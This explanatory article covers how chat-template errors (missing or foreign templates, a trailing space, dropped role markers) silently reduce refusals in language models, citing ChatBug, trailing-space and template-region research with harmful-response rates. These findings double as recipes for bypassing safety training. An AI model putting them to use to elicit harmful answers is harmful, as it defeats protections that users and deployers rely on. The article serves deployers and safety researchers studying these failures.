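# How deployment misconfiguration silently removes safety behaviour from fine-tuned language models

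## How a chat request becomes the text a model reads

Chat models such as ChatGPT or Llama answer messages but refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Their developers trained them to do both using text in a particular format, with fixed markers showing where each message starts and who sent it. Anyone who later puts such a model into use (a deployer) has to reproduce that format. If the deployer's software gets the format wrong, which is an integration error, the model is unchanged but receives text in a form it wasn't trained on. It usually still answers in fluent sentences, and no error message appears, but it may refuse harmful requests less often than it did in the developer's tests. A fault like this, which produces plausible output and no warning, is called a silent failure.

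### From base model to chat model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens and looks up each one's number in the model's vocabulary. The model uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software generates an answer by repeatedly picking one of these tokens, appending it to the sequence and running the calculation again.

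Developers first train a model on a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it gets, so after a question it may produce an answer or, as in an exam paper, three more questions. To turn it into a chat model, developers train it further on conversations, a step called fine-tuning. *Chat templates*, published by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, explains that the chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, which now contains the conversation and extra tokens that mark its structure.

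Refusal is trained in the same way. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs them with responses that decline, and trains the model on the pairs. Usually, in a second stage, people or another model compare alternative answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the preferred ones, so that declining a harmful request scores higher than helping with it. This training makes the tokens that begin a refusal more likely after a harmful request, but it doesn't add a separate filter.

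Each of these training examples has the chat format around it, which matters for integration errors. The machine-learning author Raschka notes in *why prompt templates matter* that many training pipelines score the model only on the response, but the markers and instructions remain in the input, so the model learns the response as a continuation of them. Let *m* be a list of messages, *T*(*m*) the token sequence that format *T* produces from it, and *y* an answer. Safety training raises *p*(*y* | *T*(*m*)) for refusals *y* when *m* is harmful. A deployer with a different format *T′* gets answers from *p*(*y* | *T′*(*m*)), which the training never adjusted directly. The two distributions may well be close, because the words of the request are the same and models generalise, but only experiments can show how close.

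Other parties often train a model further after its developer releases it. A company may fine-tune a finished chat model on its own customer letters, usually with no refusals among the examples, or it may start from the base model and do all the chat training itself. Later fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the format is right, so it is a separate cause from an integration error, though one model can have both problems. Fine-tuning can also introduce a new format. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were both trained from the base model Mistral-7B, but Mistral-7B-Instruct's format puts a pair of tags around each user message, while Zephyr-7B's puts a token naming the speaker before every message.

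### One request, piece by piece

An application normally sends a list of messages, each with a role and some content, and does not write these markers itself. Meta's *Llama 3.1* defines the three main roles: "system" sets the context, typically with rules and guidelines; "user" is the person's input; and "assistant" is the model's response. The deployer writes the system message, which is better known as the system prompt. A system prompt that tells the model to avoid harm is called a safety prompt.

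A chat template, a small program usually written in the templating language Jinja, then turns the list into one sequence. Hugging Face's *Template writing* gives a minimal example that loops over the messages, prints a role marker, the message and an end token for each, and finishes with an assistant marker if the caller asks for one. Most of the markers are special tokens, which are reserved vocabulary entries that the tokenizer converts to a single number each.

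A chat request might contain two messages, taken here from the examples in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama 3. The system prompt is "You are a helpful AI assistant for travel tips and recommendations" and the user's message is "What is France's capital?" The correct sequence, in which line breaks are also part of the format, opens with a start-of-text token. A header follows, made of a special token, the word "system", another special token and a blank line. The system prompt comes after the header and ends with an end-of-turn token. The user's message has the same structure, with "user" in its header. The sequence ends with an "assistant" header that has no message after it. This header is called the generation prompt, and it puts the model at the point where an answer always began in training. The model writes the answer and then an end-of-turn token, at which point the software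 stops generating text.

The table gives this sequence and five faulty versions of it. "Instruction" stands for the text of the system prompt and "question" for the user's message.

| Case | What reaches the model, in order |
|---|---|
| Correct | start of text · system header · instruction · end of turn · user header · question · end of turn · assistant header |
| Template missing | start of text (if the tokenizer adds it) · question |
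| Another model's template | foreign opening marker · "system" · instruction · foreign closing marker · foreign opening marker · "user" · question · foreign closing marker · foreign opening marker · "assistant" |
| No system prompt | start of text · user header · question · end of turn · assistant header |
| Duplicated start token | start of text · start of text · the rest as in the correct case |
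| No generation prompt | start of text · system header · instruction · end of turn · user header · question · end of turn |

Without the template, the chat model receives a start token followed by the user's text, the same format Meta prescribes for the base model. Nothing in the sequence marks it as a conversation, and the system prompt may also be missing.

The foreign template in the table is ChatML, an OpenAI format that many other developers have copied. Llama 3's vocabulary has no entries for ChatML's markers, so the tokenizer breaks them into ordinary fragments of text, even though a person reading the prompt would find it clear. The same mistake can happen between models from one developer, because their templates can differ. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama 2 shows one pair of tags around the user's message and another around the system message, while Meta's *Model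 Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama 4 shows Llama 3's layout with renamed header and end-of-turn tokens.

Leaving out the system prompt still produces a correct sequence; Meta, for example, treats the system message as optional. The omission causes problems only if the deployer, or the developer's safety tests, relied on what the message contained. An application that sends no system message may still get one from the template. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) points out that the template of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 inserts a default sentence about who made the model, while the template of its successor, Qwen 3, does not. The template of OpenAI's gpt-oss models moves the application's "system" message into a "developer" role and fills the real system slot with settings such as the date and the amount of reasoning, according to *Chat Templates*, an article in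 the newsletter Asimov's Addendum.

Duplicated start tokens come from applying the chat template and tokenizing in separate steps. The template already writes a start token, so if a programmer has it produce plain text and then tokenizes that text with the default settings, the tokenizer may add a second one. Hugging Face recommends doing both steps in one call for this reason.

Without a generation prompt, the sequence ends just after the user's turn. The model may then write the assistant header itself and reply normally, or, as Hugging Face's guide warns, it may continue the user's message instead of replying. The guide lists Llama as a family that needs no generation prompt. That fits Llama 2, where the answer directly follows the tag that closes the user's message. But Llama 3's format includes an assistant header before the answer, so a deployer who applied the guide's remark to Llama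 3 would wrongly leave the header out.

### Where the parts are kept, and who can change them

The developer normally publishes the template with the weights, in the tokenizer's configuration file. According to AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, customers who bring their own models to Amazon's cloud can put the template in that file or in either of two separate template files. If a model has no template, Hugging Face invites people who do not own the model to propose one.

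Many people download a third party's conversion of the developer's files, made to run on ordinary computers and often stored in a single-file format called GGUF. The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, defines fields for a copy of the template and for the numbers of the start and end tokens. It recommends these fields but doesn't require them. If one is missing, the specification leaves the program reading the file to assume a default or stop with an error, as appropriate.

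An inference engine is the software that loads the model's weights and produces the output. It usually takes the template from the model's files, but the operator can override that template. Debian's August 2026 manual for the server of llama.cpp, a widely used engine, lists more than fifty built-in templates that an operator can select by name, including four variants for Llama 2. Ollama, another engine for personal computers, documents a riskier default for imported models. Unless the user importing the model supplies a template, Ollama sends the person's text verbatim, without markers. The default template has no slot for a system prompt.

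A host, a company that runs models on its servers and sells access, makes these choices for all its customers. The application's author controls the message list and usually the system prompt. vLLM's *Online Serving*, the documentation for an engine common on servers, describes one interface that takes message lists and applies the template, and another for plain text completion. An application that uses the plain-text interface has to build the whole string itself, including the markers, so its author controls much more. Customers of closed models can't do this, and often can't see the format either. When OpenAI published the gpt-oss format, Anthropic and other leading developers still kept theirs private.

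Because several parties handle a template, it can be correct at one stage and wrong at the next. *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, describes such a case. A user running a converted copy of Google's Gemma 4 in Ollama noticed odd behaviour. The converted file still held the full template, but Hugging Face's servers delivered a separate 159-byte template along with it, and Ollama used that one instead. The copy that Ollama distributes itself did not seem to have the problem. The user could not tell whether the converter or Hugging Face was responsible.

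### Why nothing crashes

Unlike most software, a language model does not raise an error when its input is in the wrong format. It computes next-token probabilities for any sequence of token IDs from its vocabulary, up to the maximum length, and nothing in the weights tests whether the sequence resembles the training data. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023), the post that introduced saved templates, calls the wrong format "a silent error" and an especially dangerous one, because the model just performs worse and the cause is very hard to find.

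Any check therefore has to be in the surrounding software, where practice varies. vLLM returns an error for every chat request if the model has no template and the operator has not supplied one. Engineers call this failing closed, which means stopping when something is missing instead of guessing. In 2023, Hugging Face's Transformers library still used a default template for each model family when a model had none, which Hugging Face itself described as a source of silent bugs. An error message in the forum thread *vllm worker OpenAI stream* shows that the library no longer allowed such defaults as of version 4.44.

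Other programs use a default template when they can't find or read the model's own. *tool-call* (ochafik, 2025), a February 2025 change to llama.cpp, made the engine fall back to ChatML when it could not parse a model's template. According to a reply in the forum thread *What Is the Right Way to Configure GGUF Models?*, one loading library falls back to the Llama 2 format if it finds no other template. These defaults work if the model happens to use the same format, but otherwise the program keeps running with the wrong template instead of showing an error.

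Failing closed, however, catches only a missing template. A template from a different model passes the check, and so does a correct template with an empty system prompt. A template can include explicit errors for misuse, such as roles in the wrong order, but it cannot detect that it is being used with the wrong weights. Reading the finished prompt can also miss errors. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* shows that a server's prompt can look identical to the training text when printed but consist of different tokens, because the training software tokenized the pieces before joining them, while the server joined the text before tokenizing it.

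### How researchers measure refusal

Because the fault gives no signal, detecting a loss of safety behaviour means sending the model harmful test requests and counting the harmful answers. The harmful-response rate is the share of those requests that get a harmful answer. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when the test involves no attack.

An easy way to count harmful answers is to search each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and treat every answer without one as harmful. But this counts an answer that apologises and then gives the instructions as a refusal, and a refusal in unusual words as harm. It also miscounts some integration errors, because a broken format can make a model repeat the question or produce nonsense, and neither contains a refusal phrase. Suppose that, of 100 harmful requests, 60 get a refusal, 25 get real help and 15 get an echo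 of the question. Phrase matching gives a harmful-answer rate of 40%, when the true rate is 25%. If the same model never echoes the question under the correct template, part of the apparent loss of safety is a loss of coherence.

The alternative is a judging model, a second language model that receives the request and the answer and decides whether the answer is harmful. A judge can recognise an echo or a half-hearted apology. But it may count a confident answer as harmful even when its instructions would never work, or pass a dangerous answer presented as a story. The rate depends on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions, so figures from papers that use different judges are hard to compare, and researchers do well to check a sample by hand. The judge also has its own chat template. One version of Llama Guard, Meta's family of models for classifying unsafe content, has a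 template that expects message content in a different structure from most others. The vLLM engine tries to detect which structure a template needs and lets the operator correct a wrong guess.

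## A chat template that is missing or belongs to another model

Researchers have measured the effects of both mistakes by sending the same harmful requests to a model in the right format and in wrong ones. The best-known results come from *ChatBug*, a security paper that tested eight chat models (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI in 2025). The paper treats the changed format as an attack by a malicious user, but its measurements also apply to accidental errors, because the model receives the same tokens if a deployer's software makes the same change.

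### The ChatBug measurements

The requests came from AdvBench, a public set of 520 instructions written to provoke harmful answers. Jiang and colleagues sent each request in the model's own template, with every marker removed, and in a foreign template. The two foreign templates were ChatML and a plainer format from the open chat model Vicuna, with "USER:" before the request and "ASSISTANT:" after it. They scored every answer twice, once by searching for refusal phrases and once with Llama Guard 2. The table gives the harmful-response rates from Llama Guard 2. In model names, "7B" means seven billion weights.

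| Model | Own template | No template | ChatML | Vicuna's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | (own) |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | (own) | 77.7% |

Without a template, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 260 of 520 requests, up from none with its template. Llama 2 7B, an older model from the same developer, gave harmful answers to only about one in eight requests without a template. Mistral 7B answered more than a fifth of the requests with its own template and more than twice that share without one.

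Refusal-phrase matching gives higher figures than the judge, especially for Vicuna, whose rate without a template was 90.6% by phrase matching and 40.4% by the judge. At least half of Vicuna's answers therefore contained no refusal phrase and no harm that the judge detected. Some of these may have been echoes or nonsense, and others harmless replies without a stock refusal. For the other three open models, the two methods differ by less than 16 percentage points, and both show a large rise.

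Jiang and colleagues also measured how much more probable a harmful opening became without the markers. In the notation used earlier, they calculated *p*(*y* | *T′*(*m*)) / *p*(*y* | *T*(*m*)), where *y* is the opening of a harmful answer, up to ten tokens long, and *T′* leaves out all the markers. Averaged over 50 requests, the ratio reached about 10<sup>10</sup>. This shows how strongly the markers suppress a harmful opening, but not how often one occurs. A particular ten-token opening could go from a probability of 10<sup>−15</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> and still almost never appear. An average of ratios can also depend heavily on a few extreme cases, so the harmful-response rates are a better guide to what a deployment would do.

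### Why a wrong template often did less damage

For three of the five models, a foreign template was much better than none, even though it adds text that the model never saw in that position during its chat training. Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers stayed at 0.2% with ChatML. Mistral 7B produced fewer harmful answers with either foreign template than with its own.

The judge's low rates for Mistral and Llama 3 reflect refusals, not incoherent answers. Nonsense would have raised the phrase-matching scores, which count answers without a refusal phrase. Mistral's score instead fell from 24.0% in its own template to 12.9% in ChatML and 10.8% in Vicuna's format. Llama 3's was 1.3% in ChatML, so nearly every answer contained a refusal phrase.

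Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training can transfer from one template to another, plausibly because both foreign templates still present the text as a conversation. They label the request as a user's, and they end with the word "assistant", as Llama 3's own template does. A bare request has neither label, so the model may treat it as text to continue. Finding where in the model this difference arises would require experiments on its internal workings.

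The transfer is unreliable, though. Vicuna gave harmful answers to 37.9% of requests in ChatML, nearly as many as with no template, and GPT-3.5 did as badly in Vicuna's format as without markers. Jiang and colleagues ruled out the vocabulary as a sufficient explanation. A tokenizer without entries for the foreign markers has to split them up, but Vicuna's developers built it on Llama 2 and kept the same vocabulary, so both models receive ChatML as identical fragments. Llama 2's chat version still gave harmful answers to only 3.3% of requests. The difference must come from how the two were trained after the base model.

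This matters when software applies a default template. For imported models, Ollama's default passes on the person's text without markers, the condition that raised the rate in all five models. With a program that falls back to ChatML, Llama 3 and Mistral would still have refused most of the requests, but Vicuna would not have. Jiang and colleagues did not try the Llama 2 format, another such default, on other models. A deployer can't know in advance which kind of model they have, and another model's template that happens to preserve refusals makes the mistake harder to discover.

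### Why the test left out Claude and Gemini

Jiang and colleagues could not run the template tests on the other three of the eight models, Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro. These models' interfaces accept a list of messages, and the company's servers build the template, so a customer cannot omit the markers, deliberately or by accident.

Whether a customer can get the chat template wrong depends on the interface. OpenAI's own service did not let customers alter GPT-3.5's template, but one of the interfaces Microsoft offered for the same model on Azure let them write the whole prompt, including the template's markers. When the interface builds the template, the company running the model still has to get the format right.

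### What newer models do

The ChatBug models date from 2024 or earlier. *Bypassing Gemma and Qwen safety with raw strings*, a January 2026 post by the pseudonymous blogger teendifferent, reports a test of four newer and much smaller open models. Without the template, refusals fell from 100% to 60% for Google's Gemma 3 1B and from 80% to 40% for Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B, while SmolLM2 1.7B refused nothing. teendifferent concluded that developers were "treating client-side string formatting as a load-bearing safety wall", meaning that safety depended on application code. But this was one person's weekend experiment. The rates quoted here are all multiples of 20%, so the test may have used only five prompts, and the sizes of the drops deserve little weight.

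Three research groups published larger measurements later in 2026. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) repeated ChatBug's missing-template test on six models with all 520 AdvBench requests. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied how small models change when they learn from larger ones, but for comparison it also tested three unmodified models on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) compared two models on its own set of 210 questions.

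| Model | Measured by | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Shen and colleagues | under 3% | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Shen and colleagues | under 3% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Shen and colleagues | under 3% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | Shen and colleagues | under 3% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Shen and colleagues | under 3% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | Shen and colleagues | 11.7% | 73.1% |
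| Llama 3.2 3B | Budathoki and colleagues | 12.2% | 35.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Budathoki and colleagues | 17.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Budathoki and colleagues | 11.6% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Kim and colleagues | 16.7% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | Kim and colleagues | 42.4% | 24.3% |

The rate rises in ten of the eleven rows, and the rise for Llama models appears in all three papers. I have little confidence in the exact sizes of the increases.

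The groups used different requests and scoring, and even the two tests of Llama 2 7B without a template gave different rates, 12.7% in ChatBug and 28.9% here. Shen and colleagues scored answers with phrase rules. On 520 hand-labelled answers, the rules wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless ones, so Qwen 2.5 7B's 5.8% could be mostly error.

Gemma 2 2B's small rise is doubtful for a similar reason. Budathoki and colleagues ran a second test without the template's markers, and the rate was 17.8% instead of 14.5%. This three-point gap between two nearly identical conditions is about as large as the supposed effect. The results for the other two models are firmer, because the second test gave almost the same figures and SORRY-Bench, a separate set of requests, also showed a rise of eight or nine points for each.

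Qwen3 4B is the real exception, since removing its template lowered the rate by 18 points. The scoring may explain part of this, because Kim and colleagues had a judging model rate each answer from 0 to 1 and counted anything above zero as harmful. They also describe Qwen3 4B as tending to reinterpret a harmful request in a safe way instead of refusing outright. Such an answer discusses the subject, so a strict judge could easily score it slightly above zero. The choice of judge affected results elsewhere in the study: for one set of Llama 3.1 8B answers, the judging model rated 32.9% harmful, human raters 24.8% and OpenAI's moderation tool 5.7%. Still, other sizes of Qwen3 showed the opposite effect, and nobody has established why.

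All the models in the table have eight billion weights or fewer, and the newest, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, came out in 2025. There are no comparable figures for the much larger open models that commercial hosts run.

### Templates with parts missing

A template can also be incomplete, for instance if someone rewrote it by hand and forgot a token. Budathoki and colleagues tested this on HarmBench by removing one kind of marker at a time.

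| Model | Full template | No start or end tokens | No role markers | Request only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

In all three models, losing the role markers did more harm than losing the tokens that mark the start of the text and the end of a turn. This fits the idea that another model's template preserves refusals by keeping the labels "user" and "assistant". For Llama 3.2, the harm also grew as more of the template was missing.

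Qwen 2.5 3B doesn't follow that pattern. It gave harmful answers to nearly half the requests when only the role markers were missing, but to about a third when the whole template was missing. A deployer therefore can't assume that a template with a small error will preserve most of a model's safety behaviour.

### Whether the deployer would notice

A missing template does not always ruin the model's ordinary answers. When it does, the problem is smaller, because the deployer will look for the fault. Shen and colleagues also measured the effect on ordinary answers, using 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Without its template, Llama 3 8B lost 30.2% in accuracy, and in one published example it kept repeating a meaningless phrase. Anyone who tried this deployment would probably notice that something was wrong.

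Llama 2 7B lost only 1.2% in accuracy, while its harmful-response rate rose from zero to 28.9%. Qwen3 8B lost 3.6% and Gemma 3 4B lost 7.0%, which a deployer could easily blame on the models' small size. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 22.7% in accuracy but little or none of its refusal behaviour. General performance is therefore a poor guide to whether safety behaviour has survived. However, multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, and a missing template might show up sooner in long conversations, where the model has to keep track of who said what.

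### The objection that open weights are never safe

Several readers on the forum Hacker News thought teendifferent's test was pointless. One wrote that of course changing the tokens changes the behaviour, since that is how models work. kouteiheika made the more serious objection that safety measures are "completely pointless for open-weight models", because anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training fairly easily.

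People can deliberately remove a model's safeguards. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in June 2025, includes two ways of doing this so that researchers can measure what the model will then do. Someone who wants an unsafe model therefore doesn't need a template error, and correcting the template won't stop them.

But the objection concerns people who choose to remove the safeguards, and an honest deployer has made no such choice. Suppose a school runs a homework assistant on its own server and chose the model partly because the developer's tests showed that it refuses dangerous requests. If the school's software drops the template, those results no longer apply to the model as the pupils use it. The pupils don't hold the weights, can't inspect the prompt and never agreed to use a model without safeguards. A pupil who wants something dangerous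 can also get it by asking, without the skill or effort needed to remove the safety training.

The harm depends on how much knowledge the model contains. A model with one billion weights may give bomb-making instructions that don't work, and to that extent the readers who were unconcerned by the January test were right. FAR.AI's researchers warn that stronger models contain more knowledge and so become more dangerous once their safeguards are gone. The same would apply if the safeguards were lost by accident.

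kouteiheika also complained that safety training makes models worse at everything else. This bears on the choice of remedy, since Jiang and colleagues could train Vicuna to refuse in the wrong formats they tested only at some cost to its quality as a chat model. Sending the correct template has no such cost, and in Shen and colleagues' tests it gave all six models better accuracy than sending none.

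## One extra space, and why the last tokens before the answer matter

A template can have every marker in place and still be wrong by one character. Lin, Brown and colleagues (*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, 2024) discovered this by accident when an error in another experiment added a space to the end of Vicuna 7B's template. The model then often answered harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused.

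### The trailing-space test

The researchers deliberately repeated the mistake on other models. They took 100 requests from AdvBench, placed each in the model's default template, and collected answers with and without a single space after the template's last character. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The two lead authors checked this rule against their own reading of 80 answers and agreed with it on 74. The table gives harmful-response rates from the fuller version that Lin and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025.

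| Model | Default template | One space added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% |
| Llama 1 7B | 1% | 92% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 22% | 79% |
| Vicuna 13B | 1% | 72% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 37% |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

Larger size did not reliably protect models. Qwen2 72B, the largest model tested, refused every request with its default template but failed to refuse more than a third of them when the extra space was added.

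The scoring rule made six errors in 80 checks, so it is too rough to show whether MPT and Llama 3 changed. It also counts some harmless answers, such as the bulletin Vicuna wrote when asked for fake news, which announced that the moon had landed on the White House. But errors on this scale can't account for a rise from 3% to 100%, or from 8% to 62%.

An engineer can easily add a space by accident, as Lin and colleagues point out, and will have trouble spotting it in a long template. The error is also hard to notice in ordinary use. With the space, Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell only from 38.7% to 36.3%, while its harmful-response rate nearly tripled.

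Other stray whitespace did less damage to Vicuna. Two spaces at the end gave a rate of 21%, and a line break gave 26%. For Mistral the rates were 49% and 53%, almost as high as with one space. The position of the space mattered much more. Vicuna's rate stayed at 3% when the space came at the start of the template or just before or after the user's request, and when there were double spaces between the template's parts. The researchers tested position only on Vicuna.

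They also tested models with each other's templates. Most gave more harmful answers than with their own, though Mistral was the exception, as in the ChatBug tests. But when a space followed the template, every model gave the most harmful answers with its own, so using the correct template does not protect against this fault.

### Why a space can start a list

Lin and colleagues propose an explanation that begins with the tokenizer. Nearly every English word follows a space, so tokenizers usually store the space and the word as one token, such as " sorry". Vicuna's template ends in "ASSISTANT:", and the first token of a normal answer includes the space before the word. If the template ends in a space instead, the tokenizer makes that space a separate token, which is rare in the model's training text.

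To find out where lone spaces occur, the researchers ran 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web pages, through the models' tokenizers. A number followed the lone space at least 96% of the time with five of the six tokenizers, and 53% with Falcon's. A model trained on such text is likely to continue a lone space with a number, and an answer that starts with "1" is probably a list of steps. Lists are also common in helpful answers, appearing in roughly 27% of a collection of about 365,000 chatbot answers with the refusals filtered out.

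The models' first tokens partly support the list explanation. None of the models began an answer with a number without the space. When the space was added, the predicted first token was a number for 98% of requests to Guanaco, 97% to Mistral and 82% to Vicuna. But ChatGLM and Llama 1 never switched to numbers, and their harmful-response rates still rose by 54 and 91 percentage points, so this explanation covers only some of the affected models.

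The extra space changed most of the tokens that an affected model was likely to start with, whatever their type. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, the 100 most likely first tokens stayed almost the same. MPT doesn't fit this pattern, because its likely first tokens changed about as much as Vicuna's but its rate barely moved.

Two closed models provide some further support for the link between numbers and harmful answers. With a final space, the rate of harmful answers stayed at 0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell from 19% to 15% for GPT-3.5. With the digit "1" in place of the space, the rates rose to 28% and 58%, respectively.

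Llama 2's resistance seems to come from a pattern it learned in chat training. It can't come from the tokenizer, which Vicuna and Guanaco share. Llama 2 began every answer with a lone space, but if the template already ended in one, it generated the first word directly. Llama 1 also began with a space, but it added another even if the template ended in one.

Lin and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning Vicuna 7B twice on the same 1,000 example conversations, once unchanged and once with a space added before each answer. When the template ended with a space, the first version had a harmful-response rate of 99% and the second 23%. This is good evidence that training on the space protects against it, though other punctuation could still elicit harmful responses from the second version. The explanation doesn't account for Llama 3, whose answers did not begin with a space.

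### The tokens between the request and the answer

The space had its effect in the last position before the answer. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what it calls the template region, the tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's, in six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. A language model processes text from left to right, so the markers before a request can't carry information about it. The template region comes after the request, and the model computes the first token of its answer at the region's last position.

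Leong and colleagues argue that safety training leads models to rely too heavily on this region when they refuse or comply. They call the result template-anchored safety. Their evidence comes from three kinds of measurement.

They began with attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a model. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier position, and a position with a larger weight contributes more to the current one. The researchers paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length. For each head, they added up the weights that the last position gave to a region *R*, which was either the request or the template region. If α<sub>*R*</sub> is the average of this sum, the shift for that head is

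δ<sub>*R*</sub> = α<sub>*R*</sub>(harmful) − α<sub>*R*</sub>(harmless).

Large shifts in attention were more often towards the template region than away from it, and more often away from the request than towards it. For example, one head in Llama 3 8B gave most weight to the word "tea" in a harmless request, but to the template token "assistant" when the request was harmful.

Attention weights show where information might come from, but not whether it affects the answer. Leong and colleagues therefore changed the information directly, with a technique called activation patching. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced the values that its heads took from one region with the values from a harmless request, and left the other region alone. They then calculated *m*, a score from the model's last layer that is higher when the model is about to comply. The effect of a patch is

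[*m*(harmful, patched) − *m*(harmful)] / [*m*(harmless) − *m*(harmful)],

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the harmful request ends up with the score of a harmless one. In the template region, patching a few important heads was enough for a large effect. Patching the request itself did much less in most models, even with many heads.

The change in score carried over to whole answers. On HarmBench, patching the template region got the models to comply about as often as three published jailbreak methods did, and sometimes more often, without changing the user's words. The difference between patching and the other methods was clearest for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, on which the other methods had limited success.

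The last measurement used probes, simple classifiers that detect a property in a model's internal values, to look for signs of harmfulness at each position of Llama 3 8B's template region. When the model refused a disguised harmful request, these signs rose sharply in the middle layers at the last few positions, from "assistant" to the line break after it. They stayed weak when the disguise worked.

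*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the assistant header into partly written answers and found a similar pattern. The model's internal values at the header separated harmful from harmless text much more clearly than those at the last token of the answer itself. An ordinary line break in place of the header was far less effective.

This could plausibly explain the results with missing and foreign templates. Without a template, the positions where the model normally combines the evidence of harm don't exist, and the answer directly follows the user's text. The word "assistant" near the end of the ChatML template may have been enough for Llama 3 to keep refusing. But this connection is an inference, because Leong and colleagues altered values inside correct templates and didn't remove or swap any. The template region also can't be the only source of refusal, because Llama 3 8B without any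 template still gave no harmful answer to half of the ChatBug requests.

### Safety training that stops after a few words

The trailing space also shows how much depends on the first token of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens a model writes, and that further into an answer the chat model behaves much like the base model. They call this shallow safety alignment.

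To measure it, they took 330 harmful requests *x*, each with a harmful answer *y*, and compared a chat model with its base model at every position *k* of the answer. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D*<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>chat</sub>(· | *x*, *y*<sub><*k*</sub>) ‖ π<sub>base</sub>(· | *x*, *y*<sub><*k*</sub>)),

where π gives the probability of each possible next token after the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer. The divergence is zero when both models give the same probabilities. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

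The first words of an answer also strongly affected the rest of it. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, and Gemma's to 85.4%. When the researchers made each answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, close to those of the chat models. When they instead started the chat models' answers with text from a harmful answer, the harmful-response rate rose from near zero to more than 50% as that text got longer.

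Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People who write refusals for training don't normally start to help and then stop, so the model isn't trained to recover from a bad start. In the later stage of training, the model generates the answers itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces harmful answers for the training to penalise.

A formatting fault can therefore remove safety behaviour just by changing the first token of the answer, because the rest follows from that token much as it would in a base model. Once an answer has started a list with "1.", it is past the point where safety training has most of its effect.

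The training method affects how quickly the effect fades. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard method with a staged one on three models, and measures how strongly each method suppresses the tokens of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one.

### Base models that refuse

Some base models refuse harmful requests before any chat training, which is evidence that safety behaviour does not depend only on the template's formatting. In a test with 100 harmful requests, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 1 7B refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

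The base and chat versions of Qwen and Gemma also seem to share an internal mechanism for refusal. Refusal in the chat models is associated with a particular direction in their activations. Removing that direction from the base models almost eliminated their refusals, and adding it made them refuse more often. The results for Llama 1 were less clear.

Newer base models may have picked up some of this behaviour from ChatGPT's refusals, which are now common on the web, or from developers' filtering of unsafe text. That can't explain the refusals of Llama 1, whose training text dates from before ChatGPT. Llama 1 also refused differently, often with short, blunt replies or claims not to understand the request.

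Formatting still matters in base models, however. The tests presented the requests as a conversation with an assistant, and the refusal rate depended on how the prompt described that assistant. Pythia 12B, another base model whose training text predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only the labels "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them with Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence. A refusal is a likely continuation of a text about such an assistant, even for a model without safety training.

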